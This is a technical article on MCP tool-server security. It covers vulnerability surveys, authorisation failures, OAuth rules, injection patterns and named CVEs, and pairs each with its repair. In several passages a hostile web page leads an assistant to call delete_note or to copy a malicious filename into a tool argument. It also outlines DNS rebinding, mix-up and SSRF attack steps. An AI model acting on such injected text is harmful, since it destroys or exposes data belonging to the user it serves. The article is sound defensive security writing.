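The CVE collection by He and colleagues also hides some authorisation failures, because it assigns each record only one type. It marks root causes separately and lets them overlap. Inadequate access control is a root cause of four vulnerabilities, twice the number filed as unauthorised access. In one of the four, insufficient authorisation let people reach a feature that runs commands. A reader could reasonably classify that flaw by the command or by the authorisation failure, and the choice would change the ranking. Even so, insufficient input validation is a root cause of 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities, so relabelling alone would not put authorisation first.

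An outside probe has a different limitation. It can show that a server responds without authentication, but testing authorisation requires at least two accounts and some knowledge of what each should be allowed to do. An outside tester can't tell whether `delete_note` should work for all employees or only for administrators. The tester may also struggle to tell whether a server was left open by mistake, because a company may want anyone to be able to search its public documentation.

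Padilla's results reflect this. The study's ten risk categories include insufficient access control, and Corvus has three tests for it, but the published results have no row for that category. The nearest figure is a count of 687 tools, across all 640 confirmed servers, that were presented as able to run shell commands and required no credentials. Padilla identified these mainly from names, descriptions and input schemas, and sent only harmless test commands, so a few may do less than their names suggest. Whatever the exact number, a tool that runs commands should not be reachable from the internet without a login, and most servers don't need such a tool.

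### What the figure of 91.8% measures

The top row of Padilla's table shows that 380 servers, 91.8% of those tested, lack OAuth. OAuth is a standard by which a server accepts access tokens from a separate login service, and each token can be limited to one user and certain actions. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token, and Padilla found some that did. Padilla gives a count of servers that let anyone call their tools without credentials only for the third round, where it was 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%).

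Padilla's discussion nevertheless refers to "the 91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers", which the measurements don't support. The 23% figure is probably too low as a measure of how many servers are open in practice, because servers with any credential count as protected. Padilla reports that servers with fixed tokens often had predictable or even empty ones, which would hardly stop an attacker. The published numbers don't allow a better estimate. The two percentages also have different denominators, 464 servers confirmed in one round and 414 tested across all four.

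Both figures leave out some of the better-protected servers. Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed the handshake, and didn't test those that answered the first message with an authentication error. According to the ethics section, testing excluded every server that required authentication, which is hard to reconcile with the keys, tokens and OAuth logins in the results.

Other surveys of live servers may have a similar bias. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) describes collecting candidates from FOFA and Shodan, two internet search engines for security researchers, and keeping only those that gave a valid reply to a handshake request. That filter would also have excluded any server that refused the handshake with an ordinary web error. According to Padilla, the study covered 7,973 servers and found that most had no OAuth.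 The newest servers no longer use the handshake, so anyone who repeats these surveys will need a different probe for them.

### Larger samples give different orders again

Hasan, Li and colleagues provide an early baseline in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025). In mid-2025 they ran SonarQube, a general-purpose code scanner, over 1,899 open-source servers and found vulnerabilities in 7.2%. The most common was credential exposure, in 3.6%. A separate scanner built for MCP flagged tool poisoning in 5.5%.

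The gap between 7.2% and the 86% that Kumar and colleagues reported about half a year later is more likely due to the scanners than to a sharp decline in tool server security. The vulnerabilities that SonarQube found belong to eight patterns, while the programs that Kumar and colleagues used matched 51 CWE entries, with queries built around the CWE Top 25. Missing authorisation, the weakness that dominated Kumar and colleagues' results, is in the Top 25, so they had a query for it. Popular projects may also have more code in which to find something. Without precision figures for both percentages, the comparison can't show which is closer to the truth.

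The largest count with a hand-checked sample is by Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*. Their system extracts the code behind each tool, has a language model propose ways to attack it, and filters the proposals with fixed rules. It produced 27,123 reports for 10,121 servers:

| Category | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 9,111 | 34% |
| Injection | 8,669 | 32% |
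| Insecure design | 3,617 | 13% |
| Server-side request forgery | 3,067 | 11% |
| All others | 2,659 | 10% |

The researchers tried to reproduce all 150 reports for a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124, a precision of 83%. That makes the total more credible than most, although they warn against treating it as the prevalence of confirmed vulnerabilities. Some reports also describe the same defect. The paper is from November 2026, but the projects come from listings collected between April and July 2025, so it covers older code than the January 2026 scan.

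Access control leads again here, but this only partly supports Kumar and colleagues, because Zha and colleagues use OWASP's broad categories and count overly broad file access as broken access control. A `read_note` tool that opens files anywhere on the disk would count towards access control in their table, but towards path traversal (CWE-22) in a table of CWE entries. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list also includes SSRF under access control, so using it would raise that category from 34% to 45% for the same servers.

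Authorisation is missing altogether from the results of Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, which list 253 bugs in 118 servers.

ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that calls a tool repeatedly with varied hostile arguments. It reads each tool's description to infer what each argument should be, then checks for violations, such as a "file in the workspace" that is actually elsewhere on the disk. The researchers started with 13,875 catalogue records and ended with 273 servers on which at least one tool ran successfully. Many others failed to build or needed an account or outside service that the researchers didn't have.

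The fuzzer reported 508 candidates. By hand, the researchers rejected 103 as not vulnerable and merged 152 duplicates, which left these 253:

| Bug | Count |
|---|---|
| Reflected output (CWE-79 and CWE-116) | 115 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 64 |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 7 |
| Sensitive data sent out (CWE-201) | 5 |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | 3 |
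| Temporary file left behind (CWE-459) | 1 |

The table has no row for authorisation because this kind of fuzzer varies a tool's arguments but not the caller. It can detect that a tool opened the wrong file, but not that the server should have refused the caller.

The top row, reflected output, also needs some caution. It means that a tool returns hostile text from its arguments without neutralising it. If a web page displays the result, the browser may run that text as code unless it is escaped, but escaping it for a browser achieves little if only a language model reads it. Log injection, in which an argument adds false lines to a log, is a real flaw but rarely the most urgent one, and encoding line breaks before writing to the log is a simple fix. Without these two types, 80 of the 253 bugs remain, 64 of them path traversal.

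Ananto and colleagues also showed how much a ranking can depend on the testing method. ToFu has 74 checks, and a language model normally selects which of the optional ones suit each tool. When the researchers turned that selection off and retested the same 273 servers, path traversal fell from about 100 unverified candidates to none, while reflected output rose from about 200 to 237. Reflected output, the largest category in the table, would probably be missing if the researchers had not added a check for it after a trial run found bugs that no existing check covered.

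### How a risk index scores the confused deputy

A weakness can be common and fairly harmless, so Kumar and colleagues also score each one for risk. Their index multiplies five numbers taken from MITRE's catalogues:

*risk = likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit × modes of introduction × severity × number of consequences*

The likelihood of attack and the severity come from CAPEC, the catalogue of attack patterns, and the other three factors come from CWE. A high likelihood scores 3 and the top severity scores 5. "Modes of introduction" counts the stages, such as design or coding, at which developers can make the mistake. The last factor counts the kinds of harm CWE lists.

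One example is CWE-639, authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key. A notes server has this weakness if a caller can change the note number in a request and receive someone else's note. The fix is to check on every request that the note belongs to the caller. CAPEC has no attack pattern linked to this entry, so Kumar and colleagues used the values for path traversal: high likelihood of attack (3), high likelihood of exploit (3), one mode of introduction (1), top severity (5) and three consequences (3). The product is 135.

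They then rescale the products so that the highest becomes 100. Some of the published scores are:

| Weakness | Risk index |
|---|---|
| CWE-732, incorrect permissions on a critical resource | 100.0 |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 83.3 |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorisation | 75.0 |
| CWE-862, missing authorisation | 33.3 |
| CWE-22, path traversal | 33.3 |
| CWE-306, missing authentication | 25.0 |
| CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information | 16.7 |
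| CWE-441, unintended proxy or intermediary | 5.0 |

A server with a faulty authorisation check scores 75 and one with no check at all scores 33.3, though it is hard to see why the second would be safer. The scores differ because Kumar and colleagues gave CWE-863, the catalogue entry for faulty checks, the attack patterns of its parent entry.

The five factors also rest on less data than their number suggests. CWE gives no likelihood of exploit for 76% of its weaknesses, and CAPEC gives no likelihood of attack for 44% of its patterns. When one value is missing, Kumar and colleagues substitute the value from the other catalogue, so the formula multiplies a single judgement by itself, and "high" counts as 9 and "low" as 1. The number of consequences is also a doubtful measure of harm, because a weakness with one disastrous consequence scores lower than an otherwise identical one with three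 minor consequences.

Kumar and colleagues also score whole projects. They take a kind of average that gives extra weight to high-risk weaknesses and multiply it by the logarithm of one plus the number of findings. At this stage, a project with 99 findings scores twice as high as one with nine if their averages are the same. They then take another logarithm and rescale the results so that the lowest project gets 0 and the highest gets 100. Of the 191 projects, 47.6% fall in the "high" band and 18.3% in "very high". These bands compare the projects with one another, so a "high" score doesn't establish that a server is dangerous by any outside standard.

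Kumar and colleagues classify the confused deputy as CWE-441 and score it 5 out of 100. They don't publish the five inputs to that score. If scores are proportional to the product of the inputs, and path traversal's score of 33.3 corresponds to a product of 135, then a score of 5 corresponds to a product of about 20. Medium likelihoods, one mode of introduction, top severity and one consequence would give 2 × 2 × 1 × 5 × 1 = 20. These values are only illustrative, but they show that the formula can put a weakness near the bottom of the scale even at maximum severity.

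The formula doesn't measure the deputy's authority, although the harm a confused deputy can do depends almost entirely on it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the impact depends on which tools and resources the server can reach and on whether access controls are in place. MoviePilot's agent could run any command on the machine with administrator rights, but an agent that could only look up film titles would get the same score of 5.

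## Why do tool servers so often lack authorisation checks?

Tool servers work without authorisation checks, which is probably the main reason so many lack them. A developer who writes a notes server for their own laptop is the only user and owns every note on the disk, so a permission check would never refuse a request. If the developer later puts the same code at a public address, it answers requests as before, and no error message warns that strangers can now send them. MCP had no authorisation rules at launch, and one of its official developer kits still ships with important checks switched off.

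### Five failures that need different repairs

Suppose the notes server now runs at a web address for a whole company, and its tools take a note number instead of a file name. Anna and Ben both use it. CWE separates five ways in which its access control could fail:

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-306, missing authentication | The server never establishes who is calling | Anyone who finds the address can read notes |
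| CWE-287, improper authentication | The server asks for proof of identity but accepts bad proof | An empty token counts as a valid one |
| CWE-862, missing authorisation | The server knows the caller but never checks what they may do | Ben, an ordinary user, calls the hidden `delete_note` and it runs |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorisation | The server makes a check, but the wrong one | `delete_note` checks whether Ben may read notes, then deletes one |
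| CWE-639, bypass through a user-controlled key | The caller's choice of identifier decides whose record the server opens | Ben changes note 41 to note 42 and gets Anna's note |

Adding a login would fix the missing authentication, but it wouldn't stop Ben, who has a valid account. Stopping him requires a permission check in each tool and, for note 42, a comparison between the note's owner and the caller. Reviewers can easily overlook incorrect authorisation because a search of the code still finds a check. CIRCL's *CWE-863* lists 7,154 vulnerabilities of this type.

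Published records often blur these distinctions. Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents, and it can offer its workflows to other AI applications as MCP tools. In a Langflow security bulletin, IBM (2026) describes CVE-2026-10560 as missing authentication but labels it CWE-287. In another, IBM labels CVE-2026-12763 as CWE-306, the category for missing authentication, although the attacker needs an account and uses it to reach another user's MCP data. A search for CWE-306 will therefore find CVE-2026-12763 but miss CVE-2026-10560, which an attacker can exploit without logging in.

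CVE-2026-7663, a flaw in Langflow, has a vaguer label, CWE-285 (improper authorisation). Langflow offered the same MCP projects through two endpoints, one for MCP's older way of sending messages over the web and one for its newer way. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* (2026), the older endpoint was secure, but the newer one let callers bypass the check on who owned a project. Without logging in, an attacker could list another user's private tools, read confidential files and run tools with superuser privileges. Version 1.10.0 fixed this. Langflow's developers evidently knew that the check was necessary but didn't enforce it on both endpoints, so a reviewer who finds one protected route can't assume that the others are safe.

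The same flaw may even have two records. The description in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-7664* matches that of CVE-2026-7663 almost word for word, but OffSeq's *CVE-2026-7664* labels the flaw CWE-287.

### When a missing check is a flaw

A missing authorisation check is a flaw when the server can act for someone who lacks the rights it uses. A notes server that runs on Anna's laptop and talks to her client over standard input and output needs no login, because only the client can send it messages and it acts with Anna's own rights. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) advises such servers not to follow its authorisation rules and to take any credentials from their environment (the settings they receive at start-up).

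The answer changes if the local server has more rights than Anna does, for example through a database password that gives access to the whole company's notes. Anna could then use the server to read notes that she couldn't open herself. A check in the server's code would offer limited protection, because she could probably read the password from her own machine. It would be safer to give her a database account with only her own permissions.

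A local server also needs protection if it listens for web requests, because a website that Anna visits may be able to reach it by DNS rebinding. The attack has four steps:

1. Anna opens a hostile page, and her browser runs the page's script.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record for the page's domain so that the name now leads to 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself.
3. The script sends another request to its own domain. The browser lets it read the reply because the domain name hasn't changed.
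4. The request arrives at the notes server on Anna's laptop, which has no login and carries out the tool call.

The request still carries the attacker's domain name in its headers, so the server can refuse any request not addressed to the local machine. Requiring a token would also work, since the hostile page doesn't have one. The official TypeScript kit for MCP left its protection against this attack off by default before version 1.24.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025). He and colleagues classify the flaw as CWE-346, a failure to verify where a request comes from, whereas Cybersecurity Help's *Insecure Default Initialization of Resource in Model Context Protocol (MCP) TypeScript SDK* (2026) treats it as an insecure default. Both labels are fair, since CWE-346 describes the flaw in the finished server and the insecure default explains why servers built with the same kit would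 share it.

Langflow had a riskier default. Its automatic login makes every visitor a superuser without requiring a password. According to its description in the code, the setting should be used only in development, but it was still on by default in version 1.12.8, released in October 2026.

Later that month, IBM disclosed two critical Langflow flaws that attackers can exploit without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets them bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets them run code. Both score 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools, already has a module for the authentication flaw. The module connects to Langflow's MCP endpoint without credentials and lists the available tools, but runs none of them. Its author tested it with automatic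 login turned on.

IBM's bulletin lists the two flaws separately and rates the code execution flaw as needing no account, so an attacker may not need the bypass to run code. An earlier Langflow vulnerability, CVE-2026-9198, is a clearer example of flaws being chained. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *From Auto-Login to Full RCE* (2026) describes it as several flaws that together let an attacker without an account run code, and reports that attackers had already used it.

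Langflow 1.13.0 fixes both October flaws and turns automatic login off by default. IBM's bulletin doesn't establish whether earlier versions were safe with automatic login off, so changing that setting alone is not a reliable alternative to upgrading.

### How MCP's rules developed

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the changes through the protocol's five revisions. In simplified form, they are:

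| Revision | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation rules |
| March 2025 | A framework built on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Tool servers became recipients of tokens, and clients had to name the server that each token was for |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves to a login service |
| July 2026 | Clients had to check which login service had answered them, and an older way of registering clients became deprecated |

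Since the June 2025 change, a login service has issued the tokens and the tool server has only had to verify them. The March version of Model Context Protocol (2025) had blurred these roles by expecting tool servers to publish the kind of information that a login service publishes about itself. In November, Model Context Protocol (2025) also let servers ask for permissions in stages, so a client that only reads notes needn't request permission to delete them.

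The July 2026 change deals with a problem that is more common in MCP than in most uses of OAuth, because one MCP client may connect to dozens of servers, each with its own login service. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one of those services can try to make the client send it a login code that came from an honest one. The client can prevent this by recording the name of the service it expects a reply from and comparing it with the name in the reply. The post announcing the release candidate describes this comparison as a low-effort defence (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The defence is incomplete for now because login services don't yet have to include their names, and a client may proceed if a service neither sends its name nor advertises that it will.

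Tool servers still don't have to use any of this. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), a summary of a report by the internet company Akamai, gives the impression that the July revision makes OAuth 2.1 mandatory, but the requirement applies to login services that take part in MCP authorisation.

The sessions that the July revision removed had been a source of authorisation mistakes. PortSwigger warns of servers that accept a session identifier as proof of the caller's identity. The official Python kit had a related flaw. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482*, it looked up a session by its identifier without checking that the caller had opened it, so one authenticated client could insert messages into another's session.

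Removing sessions doesn't remove this risk, because an attacker can misuse the identifiers that servers now give the model to pass back. If Ben obtains the identifier of Anna's half-finished note and the server accepts it from anyone, the result is CWE-639 again. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of such an identifier as authentication. It recommends storing the data under both the identifier and the user's ID, and taking the user's ID from the verified token.

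### A remote call with every check in place

Suppose Anna asks her assistant to delete note 41 from the company's notes server. With the current rules, a correct call goes like this:

1. **The server asks for a token.** The client's first request has none, so the server refuses it and returns the address of a document that names its login service. It can also state which permissions, called scopes, the client needs, such as `notes:read`.
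2. **Anna logs in.** The client opens the login service in her browser and specifies that it wants a token for the notes server. She approves the request, and the client checks which service answered before exchanging the login code for a token.
3. **The client calls the tool.** It sends the token with this request and every later one.
4. **The server checks the token.** It verifies that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, and that its audience, the service for which the login service issued it, is the notes server.
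5. **The server checks the scope.** `delete_note` requires `notes:write`, which this token lacks. The server refuses and names the missing scope, and the client asks Anna for the wider permission and tries again.
6. **The server checks the record.** It looks up who owns note 41 and compares that person with the user in the verified token. It must not rely on a user name in the tool's arguments, because the model writes those.
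7. **The server deletes the note.**

The specification has strict rules about the audience and somewhat looser ones about scopes. A server should tell the client which scopes it needs, but if it doesn't, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. If a developer lists every available scope, users who only want to read notes may also grant permission to delete them.

The record check depends almost entirely on the developer. OAuth can establish that the caller is Anna and that she may delete notes in general, but only the notes server has data on who owns note 41. A server could therefore follow all the token rules and still let Ben delete Anna's notes.

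Client code can also have vulnerabilities. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported in *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) that a malicious server could redirect the login exchange and steal credentials from clients built with the Python kit. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fixed the flaw. Checks on an honest notes server would not have protected those clients.

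### Why a server must not forward the token

Suppose `delete_note` also has to remove a reminder from the company's calendar service. Forwarding Anna's token to the calendar would be easy, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

The login service issued Anna's token for the notes server. If the calendar accepts that token, it isn't checking the token's audience (the service it was issued for), and may accept tokens issued for other services too. An attacker who takes over any service that receives Anna's tokens, even a minor one like the lunch menu, could then use them to read her calendar. The notes server creates the same danger if it accepts tokens meant for the calendar. Forwarding tokens also makes it hard to trace an attack, because the calendar may log a request as coming from Anna's client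 when the notes server sent it.

The notes server should instead get a separate token from the calendar's login service that works only at the calendar. If someone steals Anna's original token, the calendar will refuse it.

Even with separate tokens, a tool server can be vulnerable if it connects many clients to an outside service under one shared client identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service doesn't ask her again. An attacker can register a new client with the tool server and send the user a link that starts a login for it. When she clicks the link, the outside service skips its consent page, and the login code goes to the attacker. This is the confused deputy problem described in the protocol's security guidance. The tool server can prevent it by asking for the user's consent to each new client before contacting the outside service.

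### What the developer kits leave to the operator

Many developers never write these checks themselves because they expect the official kit to include them. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories for its TypeScript kit, and for three of them an update alone isn't enough. Cornelißen (2026), in *MCP-SDK*, explains what operators have to do:

| Vulnerability | What can happen | Change needed besides the update |
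|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-111770 | One client receives another's replies | Create a separate server object for each request or session |
| CVE-2026-111771 | The server accepts tokens issued for another service | Switch on the audience check and supply the token's audience |
| CVE-2026-111768 | A single request uses up the server's memory | Set a limit on the size of tool inputs |
| CVE-2026-111769 | A client forwards keys and request contents to another domain after a redirect | None |
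| CVE-2026-111767 | Experimental background tasks are not tied to the session that started them | None |

The current specification requires the audience check at issue in CVE-2026-111771 for any server that uses MCP authorisation, but the updated kit leaves it off by default. To turn it on, an operator has to tell the kit which audience to expect and change their own verification function to return the token's actual audience. If they make only the first change, the server rejects every request. The maintainers may have wanted to avoid breaking working servers, but an operator who only installs the update still has the flaw.

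This mistake also occurs outside agent software. OSV's *GHSA-m732-5p4w-x69g* (2025) describes the same missing check in Hono, a general web framework. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55689* (2026) describes it in OpenFGA, a program built to manage permissions, which skipped the check if nobody had configured an audience.

CVE-2026-111770 can expose data even when every permission check works. MCP clients number their requests from zero, so Anna's client and Ben's client may both have a request number 0 waiting. If the operator's code uses one server object for both, the kit can match Anna's reply to Ben's request. The server then correctly fetches a note that Anna is allowed to read, but sends it to Ben. Operators could easily have copied this mistake from the maintainers' examples for Node.js and three web frameworks, which used a shared object until the fix. The updated kit does not allow a shared object,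 so affected servers stop working properly until someone rewrites that part of the code.

The maintainers had fixed a very similar leak in the kit's older 1.x version in February 2026, but the problem reappeared in the newer 2.x packages. Docker's *CVE-2026-25536* attributes the earlier leak to the same cause, a server object shared between clients. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) classifies it as a race condition (CWE-362), a mistake in how a program handles several things at once. That label is accurate, but a reviewer who searches only for authorisation weaknesses won't find the leak. A reviewer can test for it by sending requests from two accounts at the same time and checking that each gets its own replies.

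In May 2025, the project management software company Asana released an MCP server. In early June, it discovered that a bug in its software could expose one organisation's data to MCP users at another. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks. It said that the leak affected about 1,000 customers and resulted from the bug, not an intrusion. Its public statements didn't identify the faulty code, so the right CWE label is unclear. The cause could have been a missing ownership check or replies sent to the wrong customer.

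### What the generic requirements catch

A reviewer using OWASP's generic lists would catch most of these failures. The API Security Top 10 covers permission for each function and each object, which is enough to find the hidden `delete_note` and Ben's access to note 42. ASVS requires a service to accept only tokens intended for it, so testing that requirement would have revealed the missing audience check, whatever the kit's default. The memory flaw falls under excessive resource consumption in the API list. DNS rebinding and misdirected replies are easier to miss, because a reviewer has to know how clients reach the server and test it with more than one caller.

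These requirements all cover who is calling and what that person may do. Suppose Anna has granted `notes:write` and asks her assistant to summarise a web page. Text on the page makes the model call `delete_note` for note 41. The token is genuine, its audience and scope are correct, and Anna owns the note, so the server deletes it. The request is identical to the one her client would have sent if she had asked for the deletion herself. None of the generic requirements covers whether she wanted the note deleted, and the server can't tell from the request.

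## How does injection work when a model writes the tool's arguments?

The request to delete note 41 contained nothing that the notes server could have rejected. An injection attack, by contrast, puts hostile text in an argument that a shell, database or other program will interpret, and the server can make that text harmless by handling the argument properly.

Suppose the notes server has an `export_note` tool, which runs a converter program to turn a note into a PDF. Anna asks her assistant to export a note and to name the file as a project's web page suggests. An attacker has edited the page:

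1. The page suggests a file name that contains a semicolon followed by a command.
2. The model copies the name into the tool's `filename` argument.
3. The server compares the argument with the input schema, which requires text, and accepts it.
4. The server's code joins the name to the rest of a command line and passes the line to a shell.
5. Because of the semicolon, the shell also runs the attacker's command, with the server's privileges.

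The model behaved normally here when it copied a file name, as Anna had asked. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the model write the argument, or send the request directly without the model. The mistake in step 4 would be the same.

Researchers call such flaws "taint-style", because untrusted input passes through the program until it reaches a sensitive operation. They make up 43 of the 53 vulnerabilities collected for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, searched 39,884 open-source server projects for possible flaws of this kind and then had an AI agent try to trigger them. They confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its tool for writing files put the destination path into a shell command that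 ran with administrator rights, so an attacker could use a crafted path to take over bytebot's container. The true number in these projects is probably higher, since the study covered only command injection, path traversal and SSRF, and counted a flaw only if a model could be led to trigger it.

### The same mistake in front of different interpreters

| Weakness | Unsafe pattern | Repair |
|---|---|---|
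| Command injection (CWE-78) | `shell("topdf " + filename)` | `run(["topdf", filename])`, with no shell |
| Option injection (CWE-88) | `run(["git", "diff", version])` | Reject a version that starts with a dash or doesn't exist |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | `query("SELECT * FROM notes WHERE title = '" + title + "'")` | `query("SELECT * FROM notes WHERE title = ?", title)` |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | `evaluate(formula)` | Use a parser that accepts only arithmetic |
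| Path traversal (CWE-22) | `open(folder + "/" + filename)` | Resolve the full path, then open it only if it lies inside the folder |
| SSRF (CWE-918) | `fetch(url)` | Check the destination when connecting and after every redirect |

Running the converter without a shell prevents command injection but not option injection. A semicolon in `filename` is then just a character, but the converter may still treat a name that starts with a dash as an option.

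Parameterised queries have a limit too, because databases generally don't accept the name of a table or database as a parameter. Akamai found an injection through such a name in the MCP server for Apache Doris, an analytics database (CVE-2025-66335). The server validated the caller's query but put a separate `db_name` argument in front of it unchecked, and its validator looked only at the first part of the text. Apache issued a patch in December 2025. The usual defence is to compare the name with a list of databases the caller may use.

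An MCP server for another database, Apache Pinot, accepted entire queries and checked only that each one began with `SELECT`. Akamai points out that this check doesn't limit which tables a query can read. When the caller supplies the whole query, there is nothing to parameterise. The limit has to come from the database account, which should be able to read only the tables the tool needs.

Code injection raises the same difficulty. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, lists a data-science server that ran its callers' scripts with Python's `exec` function (CVE-2025-63603). The server tried to confine the scripts but left them all of Python's built-in functions, which a script could use to escape. A tool that only adds up figures can reject everything except arithmetic, but a data-science tool has to run code, so it belongs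 in an isolated environment with no passwords and no unnecessary network access.

Even after resolving a file path, a server can wrongly allow access outside the permitted folder. If that folder is `/notes` and the server only checks that the path starts with that text, it will also allow access to `/notes-private`. The path check in Ananto and colleagues' fuzzer avoids this by determining the file's location relative to the permitted folder.

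### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is a program that records the history of a project's files in a folder called a repository. Anthropic maintains an MCP server for Git, mcp-server-git, which an operator can start with a setting that names the one repository the server may use. Cyata, the security company that found the flaws, reports in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* that the server never checked the `repo_path` argument in each call against this setting, so a call could name any other repository on the machine (CVE-2025-68145).

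The `git_init` tool made this worse because it could turn any folder into a repository (CVE-2025-68143). An attacker could use it on the folder that holds a user's login keys, then use the server's other tools to read those keys into the model's context. Cyata also found that `git_diff`, which compares versions of files, passed one of its arguments to Git without checking it (CVE-2025-68144).

GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) and its companion records *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describe the repairs:

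| Vulnerability | Repair | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | The maintainers removed `git_init` | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Reject values that start with a dash, and confirm that Git recognises the value as a version | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Resolve both paths, following links, and confirm that the requested one is inside the permitted repository | 2025.12.18 |

The maintainers could remove `git_init` because they intended the server only for existing repositories. NIST's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) lists version 2025.12.17 as the fix, but that version hadn't been released when the record appeared. GitLab later corrected the version number to 2025.12.18, which users need for all three fixes.

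Sources also disagree about what kind of flaw CVE-2025-68144 is. He and colleagues file it under command injection and describe a shell running whatever the attacker adds. They recommend using library functions or starting programs without a shell. The advisories label it CWE-88, which MITRE calls argument injection, and the code supports that label. The vulnerable line already called a Python library that starts Git without a shell by default. The flaw arose because Git treats a value that starts with a dash as an option, and one of its options writes the output to a file of the caller's choice. The output was usually empty, so the attack wiped the file. The code already followed the advice about shells, so that advice would not have fixed the flaw.

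Cyata also ran code with help from a separate tool that could write files. A Git repository's settings can include commands that run when someone adds a file. An attacker could create a repository with `git_init`, use the other tool to write such a command into its settings, and then call `git_add` to make Git run it.

Cyata reported the path problems on 24 June 2025. Anthropic's bug-reporting programme marked the report as informative the next day, apparently because a missing path check looked harmless. It reopened the case in July, after a second report demonstrated file overwriting and code execution. The CVE records followed on 17 December.

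### When the server attacks the client

Clients also pass untrusted values to interpreters. Early AI applications could often connect only to local servers, so many people used mcp-remote, a small program that runs on the user's machine and relays messages to a remote server. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how a malicious server could take over that machine (CVE-2025-6514):

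1. Anna adds the server's address to her AI application's settings and restarts the application.
2. mcp-remote contacts the server, which requires a login.
3. mcp-remote asks for the address of the login page, and the server returns one with a command embedded in it.
4. mcp-remote tries to open the address in Anna's browser. On Windows, the library it uses for this passes the address to PowerShell, a command shell.
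5. PowerShell runs the embedded command.

The attack works as soon as Anna connects, without a tool call or a model. On macOS and Linux, where the library doesn't use a shell, JFrog could start programs but had little control over what they did. The flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity, and version 0.1.16 fixed it.

Connecting to a trustworthy server can also be dangerous if the connection is unencrypted, because an attacker on the same local network could answer in the server's place. JFrog therefore advises users to connect only to trusted servers and only over encrypted connections.

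CWE-78 fits this flaw as well as it fits `export_note`, and the defence is similar. mcp-remote should accept only web addresses and open them without a shell. However, a company that reviews only its tool servers won't check mcp-remote, so it will miss the flaw.

### The address that five organisations didn't check

An attacker may use SSRF to reach internal company pages or the credentials in a cloud provider's metadata service. In October 2026, Stanciuc wrote in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five flaws.

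According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only approved domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so adding that feature introduced the flaw.

According to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned its callers' input but then followed redirects without checking where they led, so a request to a permitted site could end at an internal address. The record, published in July, gives "a malicious data-driven prompt" as one way to start the attack. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding.

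Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake, and regards the five cases as confirmation. The cases show that well-staffed security teams can miss it, but they give little idea of how common it is, because a researcher who looks for one type of flaw will mostly report that type. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers also had open findings in October.

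The same researcher sets out the fix in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June working draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF. The draft requires servers to check the numerical IP address at the moment they connect, because DNS rebinding can change the address after an earlier check. Servers should refuse redirects by default or check each new destination the same way. The draft also recommends network restrictions outside the server's code, which still apply if the code is wrong.

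That last measure helps because developers often struggle with the others. The first patch for Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain formatted text, allowed only web addresses and blocked private IP addresses. A user then pointed out that the patch's checks had the same gaps as the project they were taken from. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) recorded an SSRF flaw in the two functions that validate addresses in mcp-fetch-server. Version 1.2.0 fixed it.

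### Why generic checklists work well here

Most of these defects are at an identifiable point in the program, where it passes an argument to something that interprets it. A reviewer can test that point by sending a hostile argument directly, without persuading a model to write it. Ananto and colleagues' fuzzer works in much this way. After the repair, the same attack should fail every time, regardless of which model the host uses or what that model has read.

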